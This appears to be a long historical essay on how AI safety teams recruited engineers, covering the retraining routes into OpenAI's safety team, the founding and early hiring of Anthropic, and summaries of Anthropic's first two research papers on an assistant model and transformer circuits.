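The reading took 40 to 60 hours, at most a quarter of six ordinary working weeks. They spent most of the remaining time getting programs to work, including a week on one bug. PPO gives an agent a small bonus for keeping its choice of actions varied, but their agent kept settling on the same few actions. They turned the bonus up as far as it would go, and nothing changed. That narrowed the search, and they found that a TensorFlow function was failing to pass the training signal back through one of its inputs.

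They also learned that a paper can leave out details that affect the results. Their PPO agent scored well below OpenAI's until they prepared the Atari images exactly as OpenAI had, turning them grey and combining several frames. These steps affected the score more than some of the bugs did.

This was very close to what OpenAI tested. Candidates for research engineer on the safety team had to write a lot of machine-learning code in the interview and discuss the subject. Ziegler admitted his knowledge was still shaky and he had got through some basic questions without understanding them well. He wished he had spent a little longer on the mathematics.

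MIRI also offered Ziegler a job, but he found OpenAI's approach more promising. He started in May 2018 and called himself the safety team's first research engineer, although Tom Brown had done similar work for it the year before. He told Wiblin and Harris that he took over coding from Christiano and Irving, which gave them more time to think about their schemes. By autumn the team had about six people. Another engineer, Jeff, had started two weeks before the interview. He was probably Jeffrey Wu, who wrote the 2019 paper on human feedback with Ziegler.

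### The guide for engineers

Olsson wrote her guide in November 2018 so that other software engineers could do what she and Ziegler had done. The first step was to check whether they needed any training, since some safety teams had jobs for programmers with no machine-learning experience. She wrote that candidates should have a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in safety, and usually a willingness to move to London or the Bay Area. She judged programming ability by whether they could pass a Google software engineering interview.

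For jobs that did require machine learning, the guide recommends these steps:

1. Read two essays on why machine-learning code is so hard to debug, to get an idea of whether you would like the work.
2. Learn the basics from an online course for a few hours a week, or ask your employer for time to study.
3. Email the team you want to join and ask for comments on your study plan.
4. Choose one relevant subject, read a few dozen of its main papers, and implement a few of the basic algorithms.
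5. Apply.

The fourth step would take at least 200 hours, which is five weeks of full-time work or 40 weeks at five hours a week. Olsson told readers not to cover the whole field, and said that well-known algorithms would probably teach them more than safety research at this stage. She had often seen people work through huge reading lists without becoming ready for any particular job. A plan to make an agent play an Atari game has a clear test of when it is finished, unlike a plan to "learn reinforcement learning".

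Someone unsure whether to start could spend a couple of days trying to reproduce a paper. Ziegler thought this would show fairly quickly whether they could stand the work, which is frustrating even for people who are good at it. Olsson was more cautious about reproducing papers, because beginners often cannot tell whether they are making progress. She preferred to go through someone else's working code until she understood the reason for every line.

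The guide lists these teams as hiring in November 2018:

| Team | Job | Machine-learning experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety team | Software engineer, to build tools for human feedback and collect language data | Not required |
| MIRI | Software engineers | Not required |
| Ought, a non-profit testing whether people can answer hard questions by splitting them up | Research engineers | Not required |
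| OpenAI's safety team | Machine-learning engineers for alignment and interpretability | Required |
| DeepMind's technical AGI safety team | Research engineers | Required |
| DeepMind's Safe and Robust AI team | Research engineers | Required |
| Google AI, which had no safety team but did related research | Research software engineers | Required |
| The Berkeley centre | Research engineers, as visiting scholars for one to two years | Required |

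OpenAI's safety team appears twice because it had grown large enough to need different kinds of engineer. Building a website to collect people's judgements, for example, takes a good programmer, who may never have to train a neural network. In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note that the need for engineers seemed even greater, and that newcomers needed to know less about AI safety than the guide implied.

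### Six weeks or six years

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that a doctorate took five or six years in the United States and three or four in Europe, where students usually needed a master's degree first. He still recommended one to people who wanted to do research and could get a place. He said online courses could teach the tools but not how to do research. Amodei also recommended a doctorate but did not insist on one. Ziegler's six weeks were a longer version of the self-test Amodei had suggested in 2017.

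Olsson divided the work into four skills: ordinary programming, implementing machine-learning algorithms, choosing research questions, and theory. This division explains much of the difference between the two routes. Ziegler could already program and practised implementing the algorithms. A doctorate is much better training for choosing research questions and for theory, and Leike was mostly talking about people who wanted to be research scientists.

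Ziegler estimated that a machine-learning researcher spends perhaps 75 per cent of the time on the same tasks as an engineer, so six weeks of practice prepared him for much of a researcher's work. The rest includes deciding what to work on. In 2018 he was mostly implementing other people's ideas, and he wanted to develop his own because he thought this would also improve his engineering decisions.

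An engineer could also take a job first and a doctorate later. Olsson thought her year or so at OpenAI would have been a good start to a doctorate, and Ziegler felt much better prepared for one than when he had begun his. Both had found it hard to be doctoral students without a clear question. Someone unsure what to study was probably better off taking a job on an existing project, because the team had already chosen the question and the newcomer could find out what the work was like.

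### Who could take the short routes

These programmes had very few places. The two classes of fellows and one class of scholars that started at OpenAI in 2018 had 20 people in total, working across all of machine learning. More money would not necessarily have created more places, because newcomers need supervision. Olsson said her group at Google was short of people with time to train others.

Self-study had no limit on places, but people needed a way to cover their living costs. Ziegler said he was in a "pretty privileged position" to spend a couple of months on it. The Effective Altruism Grants programme sometimes paid people to retrain, but it was closed to applications when the guide came out. Olsson suggested learning at work instead, which would suit a programmer with a helpful manager but not someone whose employer had no use for machine learning.

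Contacts also helped. Olsson knew Brockman, and Ziegler got his reading list from the leader of the team he wanted to join. Both thought they had been lucky too. Olsson pointed out that if she had left her doctorate in a different year, OpenAI might not have been hiring people like her.

The interview and the guide are based on two people for whom the plan worked. Wiblin recognised this and asked for stories of failure. Ziegler recalled a couple of good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team, found machine learning too unpleasant, and decided not to continue. One of them went to work for MIRI. These were mild failures, since both had got as far as a trial and had other options.

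Olsson guessed, "out on a limb", that most software developers could move into a job like hers if they had time to retrain. Ziegler was less sure, and did not think many people had tried to retrain as quickly as he had. Testing her guess would require following everyone who started on the 200 hours, including those who gave up and those who finished but never got an interview.

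## Leaving to start a company: who founded Anthropic

OpenAI had built up its safety team a few people at a time, but it lost several senior researchers and managers together at the end of 2020. On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving and that he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Amodei had started out leading the safety team, and by 2020 he was vice president of research and set OpenAI's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. The group launched the project, Anthropic, about four weeks after leaving, according to The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic*.

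### Who left, and when

The table lists the eight people usually named as founders and three other early arrivals from OpenAI.

| Person | Last role or main work at OpenAI | Left OpenAI | Counted as a founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Yes |
| Daniela Amodei, his sister | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Yes |
| Jared Kaplan | Research consultant | Unconfirmed | Yes |
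| Sam McCandlish | Led research on scaling | About December 2020 | Yes |
| Tom Brown | Research engineering lead | December 2020 or early 2021 | Yes |
| Chris Olah | Led the interpretability team | December 2020 | Yes |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | About December 2020 | Yes |
| Ben Mann | Worked on GPT-3 | By January 2021 | Sometimes |
| Tom Henighan | Research on scaling | Winter of 2020–21 | No |
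| Nicholas Joseph | Unconfirmed | January 2021 | No |
| Amanda Askell | Policy research | February 2021 | No |

Olah and Clark announced their departures on Twitter. The departure months for Daniela Amodei, Joseph and Askell come from their LinkedIn profiles. Brown's date is less certain. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* says he left in 2021, while Mint's *The seven Anthropic founders who are about to become multibillionaires* says that Amodei and six others left in December 2020. He may have resigned in December and finished in January.

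Kaplan had less to leave, since he had kept his professorship at Johns Hopkins. Expansión's *Dario Amodei no creó Anthropic solo* (2026) describes him as a research consultant who worked on GPT-3 and Codex, a model for writing computer code.

### Founders, first employees and later joiners

The number of people said to have left together ranges from seven to eleven, mainly because journalists counted different things. When Anthropic raised its first money in 2021, AI Business's *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* counted the two Amodeis and at least nine others from OpenAI. The table also lists nine others, though "at least" means there may have been more. Askell counts as an early arrival from OpenAI, but she was not among those who left in December.

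The lower numbers refer to founders. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a company with 50.1 per cent of the shareholder vote on most matters, whose members are the Amodeis and "our five other co-founders". Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* names the five as Brown, Clark, Kaplan, McCandlish and Olah. According to Mint, six of the seven founders each held between about 240.6 million and 244 million shares, a difference of less than 1.5 per cent. They seem to have divided the company almost equally, even though Dario Amodei had been far more senior at OpenAI than some of the others.

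It is less clear whether Ben Mann counts as a co-founder. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a footnote in the filing about him. According to the footnote, people often call Mann a co-founder and he has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021, but the filing's other references to co-founders don't include him. A spokesperson told Zara Stone of the *San Francisco Standard* that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

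Anthropic has been inconsistent about how many co-founders it has. Dario Amodei spoke of seven in 2024, but the company called Mann a co-founder as recently as 12 days before the filing. World Journal's *Anthropic 8天王 主導AI與金山未來*, which draws on the *San Francisco Chronicle*, counts eight. A history of hiring should include Mann with the other seven because he came from the same laboratory at about the same time, whereas the filing is about who controls the company in 2026.

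Jan Leike moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2024, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reported. John Schulman made the same move later that year and has since left. Neither was part of the original departure, though both had written papers with Amodei before it.

### What each side said about the split

In December 2020 both sides described the parting as friendly. OpenAI wrote that, from what it had heard, the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he looked forward to working with the group for years to come, and Amodei told his colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence. But neither side would have gained much from a public argument, since OpenAI had just lost its head of research and Amodei was about to recruit from the same small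 field.

In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), Mann said more bluntly of OpenAI, "We felt like safety wasn't the top priority there." According to NDTV, Amodei attributed the departure to a difference in vision and approach. By the time of Mann's interview, Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for customers and staff and benefited from a reputation as the more careful company. That doesn't make his account false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from 2020.

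Some of that evidence concerns GPT-3, which Amodei had not wanted to release immediately, according to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and soon launched its first commercial product, an API that let other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. Amodei had led the work on building large models, so the dispute was probably about when to release them and who should decide, rather than whether to build them.

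OpenAI reorganised its management on the day it announced Amodei's departure. Mira Murati, who had led the API's launch, took charge of research, product and partnerships, and Altman called safety a key part of her job. OpenAI wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Murati argued that careful use of the models in everyday products would teach the company how to deploy them safely. Her argument is a serious one, because customers find uses and failures that researchers would not think to test. But a manager responsible for both safety and sales may find it hard to delay a product.

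Anthropic's founders had no lasting objection to selling access to a model. In May 2021 Amodei expected the company to concentrate on research, but only "in the immediate term". By July 2025 Anthropic's annualised revenue was nearly $4.5 billion, most of it from its own API, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Either the founders had objected to how OpenAI sold access, or they changed their minds once they needed the money.

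Amodei probably did not object to OpenAI's stated aims either, since TIME credits him with writing most of its charter, which commits it to developing powerful AI safely. He may have doubted that its leaders would keep to the charter. Mint reports that he and Altman came to disagree about the dangers of AI's growth. The break would also have been personal, since Altman had recruited Amodei in 2016 over dinner at an Indian restaurant, according to Mint, citing the *New Yorker*. The dinner also helps to explain why Amodei chose OpenAI when he left Google.

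When Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This sounds much like Mann's account, but it is weak evidence about 2020 because ChatGPT had changed the company so much in between.

### Was this OpenAI's safety team?

How many of Anthropic's founders were safety researchers depends on what counts as OpenAI's safety team, which in 2019 included the groups working on interpretability and scaling. The number is much higher if the physicists' work is considered safety research.

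| Last main area at OpenAI | Founders, including Mann | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Research as a whole | Dario Amodei | 1 |
| Scaling and building large models | Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Mann | 4 |
| Interpretability | Olah | 1 |
| Management of safety and policy | Daniela Amodei | 1 |
| Policy | Clark | 1 |
| Learning from human feedback | None | 0 |
| Operations alone | None | 0 |

Only Daniela Amodei had "safety" in her job title. She was a manager rather than a researcher. According to The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires*, she studied English literature, worked briefly in politics, and was a risk manager at the payments company Stripe before joining OpenAI. She was also the closest the group had to an operations specialist.

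A broader count would add Olah, Kaplan and McCandlish, whose research areas were part of the safety team in 2019; Dario Amodei, who once ran the team; and Brown, who co-wrote two of its papers on human feedback. That makes six of the eight founders, all but Clark and Mann. "OpenAI's safety team left" therefore describes the founders' histories fairly well but their jobs in 2020 poorly. Half of the founders had most recently worked on scaling or large models, and none came from the group then training models on people's judgements.

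Their education was unusual for the leaders of a machine-learning company. Mint reports that three of the seven founders have doctorates. Dario Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish earned theirs in physics or biophysics. Brown has a master's degree from MIT, according to Mint, and Olah has no degree. Clark was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI in 2016, where he worked on communications and then policy.

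Three of the seven, or 43 per cent, therefore had doctorates. Including Mann as the eighth founder would put the share at either 38 or 50 per cent, because his education is unconfirmed. None of the seven had a doctorate in machine learning, the degree Amodei had recommended to newcomers in 2017.

### Who stayed, and who went elsewhere

Paul Christiano left at about the same time, but he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 instead of joining Anthropic. The theoretical work he wanted to do needs little computing power, so he could start much smaller than a company that planned to train large models. In late 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* described him as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

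The author lists of three papers give a rough idea of what each part of OpenAI lost.

| Paper | Authors | In the group that went to Anthropic | Went elsewhere | Not among the known departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) | 8 | Dario Amodei, Brown | Irving (in 2019), Christiano | Radford, Stiennon, Wu, Ziegler |
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) | 10 | Dario Amodei, Brown, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish | None | Chess, Child, Gray, Radford, Wu |
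| *Zoom In* (2020) | 6 | Olah | Carter (in 2020) | Cammarata, Goh, Petrov, Schubert |

The scaling team lost the most people to Anthropic, including both leaders of the 2020 paper and every physicist on it. The interpretability team lost only Olah that winter, but he had founded it and written most of *Zoom In*. Cammarata and Goh continued the work after he left, publishing more research on curve detectors in 2021.

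Few members of the human-feedback team went to Anthropic, but the three people who had designed the team's early schemes (Amodei, Christiano and Irving) had all left by early 2021. Engineers who knew how to run the experiments apparently stayed, and Leike arrived to lead them.

The last column gives only an upper limit on how many people remained, since some may have left without an announcement. The total number of safety staff left at OpenAI is unknown. In its December announcement, OpenAI claimed that its focus on safety research had "never been stronger" but gave no figures. In June 2021 Tech Brew (2021) reported that OpenAI was adding people to its review processes and building a system to monitor how customers used its models. This was useful safety work, but it mostly required different skills from those needed to research how to train a model to pursue the right goal.

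### The first $124 million

On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The other investors included James McClave, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz was already funding safety research elsewhere through Good Ventures, a foundation he co-founded, which worked with Open Philanthropy on many of the university grants.

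The round was about 22 times the size of the grant that launched Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and that grant was meant to last five years. AI Impacts estimated that a researcher in industry cost $300,000 a year. At that rate, the round could have paid 100 people for four years, and the eleven people from OpenAI would have cost about $3.3 million a year, less than 3 per cent of the round. Pay at the leading laboratories had probably risen since that estimate, but even at several times the rate, salaries would not have used up the money quickly.

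Anthropic wanted the money for "computationally-intensive research", which meant building large models of its own and trying to make them reliable, easier to understand and more responsive to human feedback. Safety researchers at OpenAI had shared models and processors with the rest of the company. At Anthropic they could decide what to train, but they had to find investors to pay for it.

Anthropic was advertising for researchers, engineers and people with operational experience. Its founders could already cover interpretability and scaling, but fewer of them specialised in human feedback, the third part of the plan. By its next funding round, in 2022, the company had around 40 staff. Even if all eleven early arrivals were still there, nearly three-quarters must have come later or by another route.

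### The advantages and costs of leaving together

Anthropic's founders already knew they could work together when they started the company. Kaplan and Olah had shared a house with the Amodeis in San Francisco before any of them worked at OpenAI, according to a *New York Times* account that The New Indian Express summarises, and Dario Amodei had once tutored Olah in mathematics. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that all seven founders were still together after five years. By contrast, only three of OpenAI's eleven original founders remained there in August 2024. Trust probably helped keep Anthropic's founders together, as did the company's rising value.

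The group also kept working methods that would have taken a long time to rebuild. The scaling-laws paper had depended on physicists to choose the questions and engineers to build the software, and Anthropic started with both. But Rewon Child and Scott Gray, who had worked on the paper's transformer code with Brown and Radford, are not known to have joined early, so the company still needed engineers who could make large models train efficiently.

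The disadvantage of choosing friends as colleagues is that they tend to agree. The founders had studied subjects as different as physics and English literature, but they had all worked at the same laboratory, and most had worked on large models or managed people who did. Someone who thought building such models was a mistake would have had little reason to join them. Anthropic could hire critics later, but they would be joining a company whose plan and funding already depended on building large models.

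When the founders left, OpenAI lost their skills and some of its internal critics. If Mann's account is right, those who left included the people most worried about OpenAI's priorities, and anyone who stayed and shared their concerns had fewer senior colleagues to support them. The founders may still have been right to leave, since they could test their own approach at Anthropic instead of arguing for it at OpenAI. But they also created another company building large models, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of giving safety research more time.

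## Hiring in the first year: Anthropic in 2021

Anthropic published two long research papers in December 2021, about eleven months after its founding. Twenty-two people wrote the first, and the same 22 wrote the second with three others. At least half of the 22 had worked at OpenAI. The founders probably chose most of the rest once they could hire for themselves. Andy Jones, an engineer in this second group, also wrote an essay about the kind of colleague the company wanted.

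The two author lists contain 25 different people, or 26 with Daniela Amodei, who is on neither. Anthropic had about 40 staff when it raised money again in 2022, so the lists probably cover most of the company at the end of 2021.

### The shortage of engineers

In May 2021 Anthropic was looking for researchers, engineers and operations staff. In November, *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (Jones, 2021) reported that the company wanted more people of every kind, but that a shortage of great engineers was limiting its safety work. People at several other safety organisations had told Jones the same.

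He argued that even if models like GPT-3 were not a serious threat, they might already have some of the problems of more dangerous future systems, and solving a problem early might help solve it later. Safety researchers could therefore run experiments instead of only predicting what might go wrong. But an experiment on a large language model requires hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom software, and until about 2020 few people in AI safety had learned to work on projects of that size.

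Jones exaggerated when he wrote that AI safety had "suddenly developed an empirical subfield". DeepMind and OpenAI had published safety experiments in 2017, and in 2018 Catherine Olsson had written a guide for engineers who wanted to join safety teams. The amount of software was new, because a large language model needs far more of it than an agent on a ten-by-ten grid.

Anthropic made no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, because even a prototype now took serious engineering. Some of its purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, and one of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the code that lets programs on different machines call each other. Jones described an older arrangement in which researchers wrote a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up. He thought this discouraged good engineers, who applied for research posts instead and did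 badly when employers judged them as researchers. He added that the GPT-3 paper listed two engineers first, Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who had both since moved to Anthropic.

### The engineer Anthropic wanted

According to Jones, the only firm requirements were that a candidate be a great software engineer and easy to get on with. Many of Anthropic's engineers also had experience with numerical software or distributed systems, read current machine-learning papers comfortably, thought a lot about AI safety, or knew a scarce speciality such as security or social science. Several had only one of these advantages or none. The new hire Jones had seen cause the most excitement built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

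Jones suggested that people test themselves by asking whether, given a few weeks, they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library such as PyTorch or fix a serious bug in it. He liked the test because it was close to his colleagues' daily work. Six days later, he told the Women in Machine Learning mailing list that such changes were "what all our research reduces to" (*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic*, Jones, 2021).

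When Jones met candidates, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a nuanced answer. This is hard to reconcile with his list, which made caring about safety optional. He may have meant that Anthropic preferred people who cared but would take an excellent engineer who had not thought much about it. The essay does not explain why engineers had to share the company's concerns at all. One reader asked about this, since the company seemed likely to attract talented people who did not share them.

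Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) later broadened his claim to include designers, product managers and founders.

### What readers objected to

Jones posted the essay on two forums read by many people worried about AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, because most people at the movement's meetings in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that many did not know about the jobs, and that they lacked experience with numerical and distributed systems more than with machine learning. He also said Anthropic wanted "very, very good software engineers". He thought someone who knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn enough machine learning in a few months of full-time work.

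Another reader complained that "great" was too vague. Jones said that he and several other engineers had tried hard to define it and failed, because much of the skill was tacit. His test of improving a library was also vague, because a person has to know what is wrong with the library first. A reader suggested that Anthropic publish a couple of difficult practice problems instead. Dario Amodei's 2017 advice to reproduce a published model was better in this respect, because the paper supplies the target.

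*AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* drew sharper criticism on LessWrong, the other forum. One reader argued that the question about AI and the future would favour people who spoke well. The reader expected Anthropic to see too many applicants who could talk but not program, because larger companies had probably already rejected many of them, and added that they could now rehearse their answers. Jones replied that the question was only for engineers to ask themselves, although he had written in the essay that he put it to people he met. The objection would matter much less if applicants also had to pass a demanding coding test, but Jones declined to discuss the interviews.

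Several readers could not move to San Francisco. Jones said on one forum that staff had to work in person, and on the other that they had to spend at least a quarter of each month in the city. The company sponsored visas, but that did not help an experienced engineer who was raising a child and could only work part time from home. Jones accepted that the rule lost Anthropic some talent but thought the benefits to its culture were worth it.

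The standard also frustrated people who wanted to help. A self-taught web programmer had spent four years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety. He felt that people in the field called the situation an emergency, then told everyone except the very best programmers that they could do nothing about it. Redwood Research, another safety group, had received 500 applications for a training course with 30 places. Plenty of people were interested, but Anthropic lacked people who met its technical standard. Amodei had said much the same about OpenAI in 2017, though the shortage then was of machine-learning talent.

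### The 22 authors

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes what each author did. The table sorts people by their main contribution, although several did more than one kind of work.

| Main work on the paper | Known to have worked at OpenAI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Training software, sampling and the computer cluster | Brown, Henighan, Joseph, Mann, McCandlish | DasSarma, Elhage, Hatfield-Dodds, Jones, Ndousse |
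| Experiments, data and evaluation | Askell, Kaplan, Olsson | Bai, Chen, Drain, Ganguli, Hernandez, Kernion |
| Advice | Dario Amodei, Clark, Olah | None |

Ten of the 11 people in the middle column were among the early arrivals from OpenAI. The other, Olsson, had left OpenAI years before and had since worked at Google Brain and Open Philanthropy. Danny Hernandez probably belongs in that column too, because he worked with Amodei on an OpenAI analysis of the growth in computing power, and Anthropic counted that analysis among its team's earlier research.

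The former OpenAI staff were in charge. Jared Kaplan led the project, Sam McCandlish led language model training, and Brown led infrastructure. But four of the six listed core research contributors (Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain and Deep Ganguli) are not known to have worked at OpenAI, so Anthropic was already relying on others for much of its research.

Much less is known about what the authors had done before. The next table puts each person in one group, based on their main background before joining Anthropic or, for the physicists, before moving into AI.

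| Background | People | Number known | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Dario Amodei, Henighan, Kaplan, McCandlish | 4 | 18–68% |
| Software engineering | Brown, Jones, Mann, Olsson | 4 | 18–68% |
| Doctorate in machine learning | None | 0 | 0–50% |
| Other | Askell (philosophy), Clark (journalism), Olah (no degree) | 3 | 14–64% |
| Unknown | Joseph and ten of the 11 "others" | 11 | – |

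The ranges are wide because only one of the 11 "others", Jones, has a known background. He wrote that every engineer at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety. If that description fits the four other people in his cell of the first table, the number of software engineers rises to eight, or 36 per cent of the list. The count cannot show whether Anthropic kept recruiting physicists, because all four on the list came from OpenAI.

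### An assistant at seven sizes

Askell and colleagues wanted a general-purpose assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they began with the simplest methods. They trained language models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, to see how each method's effect changed with model size.

The largest model took about $1.2\times10^{23}$ operations to train. A processor performing a hundred trillion useful operations a second would need about 38 years, so a laboratory might split the work among a thousand of them for two weeks. Brown's group wrote the software that divided the training among the processors. Tom Henighan, who has a doctorate in physics, managed the cluster. His role supports Jones's claim that the usual job titles meant little at Anthropic.

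The first method used only a prompt. Kaplan and Olsson wrote 14 imaginary conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A model that reads these before a user's question tends to continue in the same way. The researchers also wrote about 200 test questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and found that the prompt helped the models choose the better one. Larger models chose it more often. The models often avoided harmful behaviour, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing anything.

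A common worry was that safer models would be less capable, a cost called an "alignment tax". The prompt did make small models worse on programming tests, perhaps because it confused them, but it improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, so testing only small models would have given the wrong impression.

A long prompt takes up space and computing time whenever someone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a model to behave as if it had already read the prompt, by minimising

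$$L(\theta)=D_{KL}\left(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\right)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt and $X$ is ordinary text. The original model's predictions with the prompt are $p_0(X\mid C)$, and the new model's predictions without it are $p_\theta(X)$. The divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two differ, and is zero when they are the same.

This differs from training the model on the prompt. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. Given the list, the original model predicts 64 next, and the new model learns to predict 64 without being given the list. A model trained on the list itself learns to predict lists of numbers, but not to start at 64 in particular.

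Paid workers then compared about 6,000 pairs of answers. The ratings they gave rose steadily with model size up to 13 billion parameters but hardly changed between 13 billion and 52 billion. Amanda Askell and colleagues doubted that the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the similar ratings on the workers' brief instructions and incentive to finish quickly. OpenAI's researchers had needed close contact with the people who judged their summaries, and at Anthropic, Askell found and trained the workers.

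### Learning what is better

The second half of the paper was about preference models, which score answers and learn from comparisons in the same way as the reward model in OpenAI's 2017 experiments. A simpler alternative is to train a model to imitate good answers and ignore bad ones. Askell and colleagues compared the two methods on nine tasks, including OpenAI's summaries and the ETHICS questions that Hendrycks, Burns and others had written at Berkeley and elsewhere. Preference models did much better when answers could be good to different degrees, as summaries can, but had little or no advantage when an answer was either right or wrong. To test this on programming, the team collected about 500,000 Python functions, had models write new versions of each and ran the code to see which versions worked.

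Human judgements are expensive to collect, so Bai built a training set from judgements that already existed online, such as votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit and Wikipedia edits reverted as vandalism. A model first trained on millions of these comparisons could then learn more from as few as 500 new ones. The benefit appeared only in models with more than about a billion parameters. The team had not yet used a preference model to train the assistant by reinforcement learning, which Anthropic later described as the next step.

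Askell and colleagues acknowledged that comparing training methods might help people build more capable models with no concern for safety. They replied that researchers can't make such systems safer without understanding why they work. A reader had asked below Jones's essay why anyone should expect similar work elsewhere to reduce the overall risk from AI if OpenAI had perhaps increased it. The reply partly addresses that question, but it does not show that the benefit is larger than the harm.

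### Taking apart a two-layer model

The second December paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021), continued the circuits research Chris Olah had led at OpenAI, but on transformers instead of networks that classify photographs. It started with models of at most two layers that contained only attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. GPT-3, by contrast, has 96 layers and also contains layers of ordinary neurons.

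For a model with one layer, the scores for every possible next token come from

$$T=\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_h A^h\otimes\left(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\right)$$

$W_E$ turns each token into a list of numbers, and $W_U$ turns such a list into scores for the next token. For each head $h$, $A^h$ determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and $W_{OV}^h$ what it copies from them. The symbol $\otimes$ keeps these two operations separate. In the first term, $\mathrm{Id}$ means that no information moves between tokens, so it can only represent which word tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

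The heads add patterns of three tokens that need not be adjacent. For example, after an earlier "keep", a head can make "mind" more likely to follow "in" and "bay" more likely to follow "at". But the current word affects only how strongly the head draws on "keep", not which next words "keep" makes more likely, so the same head must also raise the chances of "in bay" and "at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such mistakes by reading the weights, including some that would baffle anyone who saw only the model's output.

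A two-layer model can use a more powerful method. Suppose a story mentions Orla Venn and later reaches the word "Orla" again. A head in the first layer has already added information about the preceding token to each token's list of numbers. A head in the second layer can then search for a token that came after "Orla", find "Venn" and make the model more likely to predict it next. Elhage and colleagues called these second-layer heads induction heads. One-layer models cannot form them, because an induction head needs information that a head in an earlier layer has moved.

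These models left out ordinary neurons, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and which the team had had little success in understanding. After publication, the team also found that a bug in its software had rearranged a matrix calculation incorrectly. As a result, one diagram understated the interaction between heads, but the main account of induction heads still held.

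None of the three additional authors, Neel Nanda, Tom Conerly and Liane Lovitt, is known to have worked at OpenAI, which lowers the share of known former OpenAI staff from 50 to 44 per cent. Their backgrounds are also unknown, so including them does not narrow the earlier ranges. Olah and Olsson, who had worked at OpenAI, and Nanda and Nelson Elhage, who apparently had not, developed the main ideas in conversations over about a year.

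Elhage also wrote Garcon, a program that lets researchers examine the inside of a model of any size. He and Olsson built an internal website for exploring what neurons and attention heads respond to. *Zoom In* had six authors, five of whom had built tools at OpenAI, and Olah's new group worked in much the same way with new people.

### How far the OpenAI profile continued

Anthropic wanted engineers badly, but the author lists do not show that they made up a larger share of its researchers than at OpenAI. Six of the ten people listed on OpenAI's 2020 scaling-laws paper had built its code or text data, while ten of the 22 people Anthropic listed worked mainly on training software, sampling or the cluster. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic seems to have listed nearly everyone on its technical staff. Engineers' status changed more clearly. Jones wanted them to share in the research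 from the start, whereas on OpenAI's safety team in 2018, Daniel Ziegler was mostly implementing other people's ideas.

Jones mentioned no degree in his description of a suitable engineer. Amodei had not required one at OpenAI either, but he had recommended a doctorate in machine learning and insisted on a very strong background in the subject. By 2021 Anthropic would hire excellent programmers and expect them to learn machine learning afterwards. OpenAI's safety team had begun doing this by November 2018, when it advertised for a software engineer with no machine-learning experience.

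An earlier interest in safety also seems to have become less of a formal requirement. Amodei had asked for a deep interest in 2017, while Jones listed it as an optional advantage. But Jones appealed for applicants mainly on forums where people already discussed the risks of AI, so many of them would have cared about safety anyway. At least five of the 22 authors (Amodei, Askell, Brown, Olah and Olsson) had published on safety before they joined, and all five had worked at OpenAI.

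Personal ties remained important, since many of the people who worked on the first paper had been colleagues. Jones also told readers to ask any great engineers they knew whether they could write a change for a major machine-learning library and, if so, to tell them to apply. But he also reached beyond the founders' friends by appealing publicly to strangers and answering their questions. It is unclear whether anyone got a job this way before the end of the year. The essay appeared about a week before December, so it almost certainly did not bring in anyone who worked on the first paper.

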